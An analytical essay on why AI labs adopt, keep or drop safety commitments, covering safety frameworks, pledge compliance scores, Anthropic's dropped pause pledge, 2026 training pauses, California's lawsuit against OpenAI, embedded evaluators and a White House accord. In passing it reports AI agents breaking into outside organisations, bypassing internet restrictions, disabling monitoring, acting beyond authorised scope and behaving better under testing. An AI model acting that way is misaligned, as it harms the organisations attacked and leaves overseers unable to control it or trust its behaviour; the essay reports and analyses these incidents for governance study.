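Ten months after SaferAI published these results, Anthropic gave that freedom to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR can now publish assessments of Anthropic's risks and safety practices without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's mission had not changed, and it could already afford to host a few outsiders. But by then, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, OpenAI had promised to bring in evaluators too, and six companies had signed a White House accord that calls for outside audits.

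Competitors, governments and accidents are also important influences on a lab's safety rules, alongside its stated commitments and capacity. A lab may copy a rule from a competitor, or drop one because its competitors don't have it. A government may require a rule, and an accident may embarrass labs that don't have one.

### When companies adopted safety frameworks

Safety frameworks spread from one lab to twelve companies in about two years, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR. The table shows their adoption alongside the main pledges and laws.

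| Date | Pledge or law | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary pledges to the White House; eight more follow in September | |
| September 2023 | | Anthropic publishes the first |
| December 2023 | | OpenAI publishes its own |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks | Google DeepMind publishes just before the summit |
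| February 2025 | Deadline for the Seoul promise, at a summit in Paris | Most of the other companies publish around this time |
| August 2025 | EU rules for general-purpose AI models start to apply | |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Twelve companies have frameworks |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | |

The Seoul promise included a framework, unlike the White House pledges, which covered testing, security and reporting. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. About five companies therefore had one when the year began. The new frameworks clustered around the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered. No law yet required a framework, and no AI model had caused an incident like those of 2026.

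The Seoul promise was a stated commitment, but companies without a safety mission, including Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, made it and kept it. A narrow promise with a deadline, made alongside competitors and in front of governments, seems to have predicted publication better than a safety mission did, although some smaller companies made the promise and never published.

Imitation probably explains much of what the frameworks contain. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the companies that took it up wrote similar documents. All twelve frameworks describe limits on deploying models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Fewer include the more expensive commitments. Nine state conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. The companies could also have written similar frameworks because they face similar risks, but that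 wouldn't explain why some left out the conditions for stopping.

The first frameworks came before any law required them, but companies may have written them because they feared a future law. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California's legislature passed a stricter safety bill that year, which the governor vetoed. A company that expects regulation has a reason to write its own rules first and offer them as a model.

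Lawmakers seem to have copied the labs' safety frameworks at least as much as the labs wrote them in anticipation of laws. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that includes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Nine of the twelve companies already had such thresholds. The EU's code of practice similarly calls for companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached.

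If the law requires a lab to follow its own safety framework, each ambitious commitment in that framework gives the lab another way to break the law. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation are tiny for a leading lab, but its lawyers may still prefer to promise less. One could test this by comparing frameworks from before and after January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, and checking whether competitors outside the law's reach made the same changes.

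Europe offers rough evidence of how quickly law changes behaviour. Mistral is based in Paris, but its safety framework got an F in the AI Safety Index almost a year after the EU rules began to apply. However, the EU could not enforce those rules until August 2026, after the index came out. The EU's code also lets companies show their full frameworks to regulators without publishing them, and outside graders can't give much credit for a document they haven't seen.

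### Whether companies kept their 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues scored companies on the eight White House pledges, which they turned into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each company separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the others.

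| Company | Date of signing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 47% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
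| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The scores above come from the study's table of indicators. The study's text gives lower figures for Palantir and Scale AI, but the difference doesn't affect the overall pattern.

The three companies with a clear safety mission, counting Google because of DeepMind, took the top three places. Among the seven that signed in July 2023, this would happen by chance one time in 35. But Microsoft scored only one point below Google, out of a possible 30, and the researchers had initially disagreed on a quarter of all scores, so the order near the top could easily have been different.

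Company size was a weaker predictor. The six companies worth more than $1 trillion at the end of 2024 averaged 58%, compared with 51% for the other ten. Apple, the most valuable, came last, though it had much less time than the others to act on its promises. Leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic lowers the smaller companies' average to 43%, so resources may matter more among companies that lack a safety mission.

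Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act on the promises before scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the early signers' businesses better. The White House wrote the promises with the builders of the most powerful models in mind, and some promises made little sense for a company that mostly uses other firms' models.

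Scores differed even more clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. Its six members averaged 74% and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum publishes advice on putting safety commitments into practice, so members may have learned from each other. But the six members were also all the early signers except Inflection, so it is nearly impossible to separate the forum's influence from whatever led those companies to sign first. Inflection scored no better than the later signers, but by then Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff.

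### Silence and broken promises

Because the study relies on public documents, a zero can mean silence as well as inaction. Which is more likely depends on the promise.

| Promise | Average score | How to read the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and mostly got credit anyway |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% | This was a promise to publish, so silence breaks it |
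| Research on risks to society | 55% | The wording is too vague to judge well |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Some sharing is confidential |
| Red-teaming (testing by people who try to make a model misbehave) | 35% | Companies may test without publishing the results |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | Companies have little reason to hide this |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | A secret reward scheme can't attract anyone |
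| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Publishing details could help thieves |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. The two averages for protecting them differ because Palantir scores zero in the study's text but full marks in its tables. According to the text, eleven companies scored zero, though some of them probably had good security that they didn't describe. A low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is more damaging, since a company that wants such reports has to tell people about the reward.

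The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. For example, Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

A high score also does not show that the pledge caused the behaviour, because the study has no scores from before July 2023. OpenAI says it has supported outside testing of early model versions since it launched GPT-4, four months before the pledges, so it would probably have earned some of its points without making any pledge to the White House.

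### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

A promise to publish a document is easier to keep than a promise to stop development. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In December 2025, METR still counted Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development.

The version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

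Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Suppose a lab adds r to the probability of a catastrophe by continuing to build more powerful models. Staying at the frontier also lowers by d the probability that competitors cause one, for example because they copy the lab's safeguards. Continuing is safer for the public only if d is greater than r. Nobody can measure either number reliably, and the lab making the estimate stands to earn billions if it decides that d is greater. Its competitors can all make the same argument, and if they do, no lab pauses.

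The best defence of the change is that a conditional promise can be more honest than an unconditional one. If Anthropic would have broken the old pledge under pressure, outsiders who relied on it were worse off than if they had known its limits. But the new condition is rather easy to escape, because Anthropic judges whether it has a significant lead. Bengio and colleagues found in late 2025 that even open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by less than a year.

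Concern about careless competitors would explain the change, and so would a wish to keep the revenue that a pause would put at risk. The founders' stated mission can't explain it, because the mission stayed the same. Nor can a shortage of money, because investors were competing to buy Anthropic's shares, which made the company better able to afford a pause than when it first made the pledge. The required consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not prevent the change.

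SB 53 may have contributed. Less than eight weeks earlier, it had made a company's framework legally binding, which gave companies a new reason to remove promises they doubted they would keep. But the timing is the only evidence for this, and Anthropic itself cited competition.

### Pauses, delays and a shelved release

By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had paused some training anyway, and OpenAI and Meta had also slowed down or would soon say they had. The table compares what each company had promised with what it gave up by making a decision and what happened before that decision.

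| Decision | Relevant written rule | Likely cost | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Requires safeguards during development at the highest risk level | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest planned run | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training and outside cyber tests, August | Pledge to pause dropped in February | Several weeks for part of its work | Its models had broken into three organisations |
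| OpenAI pauses most tool-using work on its most capable models, September | As in August | Potentially large, with no fixed end date | An agent got round internet restrictions |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Requires safeguards before release at high risk levels | A planned October release | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Promises to stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk | Hard to estimate | Safety and security concerns |

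OpenAI described the August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed the three break-ins in July, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The September pause followed an incident on 20 September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

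Incidents explain the timing of the pauses better than written rules do. Anthropic paused some work six months after it gave up its pledge, so the pledge wasn't necessary for a pause. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards for its most dangerous models, but testing continued until the attack in July, even though employees had noticed warning signs in May.

OpenAI's framework may still have shaped what the company did next. In early August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" risk level, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). This is close to what the framework prescribes. The most plausible explanation is that the incident prompted people to investigate, and they used the framework to decide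 how to respond to what they found.

It is hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up by making these decisions. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the August pause didn't keep the model off the market for long. It probably gave up more by shelving the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model didn't reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But few businesses would want to buy an agent that does things they haven't authorised, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back.

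Every company in the table had billions of dollars to spare. That fits the view that a lab needs resources before it can show restraint, but a struggling start-up might also pause without attracting press coverage.

Meta is the hardest case to explain by a lab's ideals. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed launching its Muse AI over safety concerns, while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The delay supported his argument that companies can restrain themselves, so he had a reason to emphasise safety over more ordinary causes. If his account is accurate, a company without a safety mission can still delay a model for safety reasons.

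### Safety promises in court

The attack on Hugging Face also led to a legal test of labs' safety statements. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta had helped secure the conditions on OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

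Bonta also claims that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

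If the deception claim succeeds, breaking a vague public promise could become expensive even where no AI law requires a lab to keep it. That would make stated commitments better evidence of what a lab will do, but it could also lead labs to promise and disclose less. Bonta's complaint draws some of its evidence from OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they keep their commitments, but a lab's lawyers may now advise against this unless a law requires the lab's competitors to do the same.

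In September 2026, OpenAI backed four California bills, including one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. A lab that expects to pay for outside audits has a commercial interest in a rule that makes its competitors pay too, but that interest doesn't make the rule less useful.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators used to test a model mostly when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model may first do damage inside the company, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by questioning a finished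 model. And a model may behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it.

Apollo Research is an evaluator and would benefit from more of this work, but its argument about timing is strong because the Hugging Face attack happened during testing.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* recounts that Dario Amodei proposed in a September essay to bring outside evaluators into the labs, and that OpenAI promised to do something similar. Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less but, like METR, can publish without permission. At the lowest level, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval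 to publish them.

METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed from a report and whether the removal was justified. This improves on the purely procedural reviews in Anthropic's earlier framework. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is a little flattering, because a bank can't ask its inspectors to leave and they work for an authority that can punish it. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it, and METR can't stop a release. Its main power is to embarrass the company, and that power should be considerable now that Anthropic has public shareholders and many business customers.

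OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in the week that California sued it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will check whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study models during training.

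Labs with a safety mission led in adopting embedded evaluators, which supports the view that stated commitments predict how labs govern themselves. But Anthropic and OpenAI had also just admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and they needed to reassure regulators and customers. Anthropic had the same mission in 2024 and 2025 but didn't give outsiders this kind of access then.

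### One accord for six companies

Six companies with very different missions signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, agreeing to the same four layers of control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. In June the president had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine powerful models before release, and the law firm sees the accord as a move towards lighter regulation.

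Each company decides how to meet most of the accord's terms. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the agreement doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or require one method of testing. One company could therefore hire an auditor to check paperwork for a week while another let evaluators work in its offices for a year, and both could claim to comply.

The White House and the companies set dates for the main steps at a meeting on 3 December, CNA reported. The table shows how far Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to have got by then.

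| Step | Target date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team to monitor safety | 31 December 2026 | Has internal risk assessors | Has an internal safety group |
| External auditor | 31 December 2026 | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Independent board committee meets to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Has a safety and risk committee | Has a safety committee, but it belongs to the foundation's board |
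| Minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | Unclear | Unclear |

None of these deadlines had passed by the meeting, so no company had missed one. The White House didn't say which companies had taken any of the steps. The organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI have named should count, because the accord's original terms accept an evaluator in place of an outside auditor. It is less clear what Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have done to find an auditor.

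This progress is only partly due to the accord. Before signing it, both companies had promised to bring in evaluators, and both already had safety committees and used outside testers. OpenAI says its new agreements support its commitments under the accord, but also that they deepen years of earlier work.

Google would be a useful comparison because DeepMind has a safety mission, but no attack by its models has attracted as much attention as the one on Hugging Face. If Google lets outsiders work inside DeepMind and publish freely, that would suggest a lab can accept close scrutiny without first having a public failure. If it instead hires an auditor for a brief annual review, the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic would look like the better explanation for how much scrutiny those two labs have accepted.
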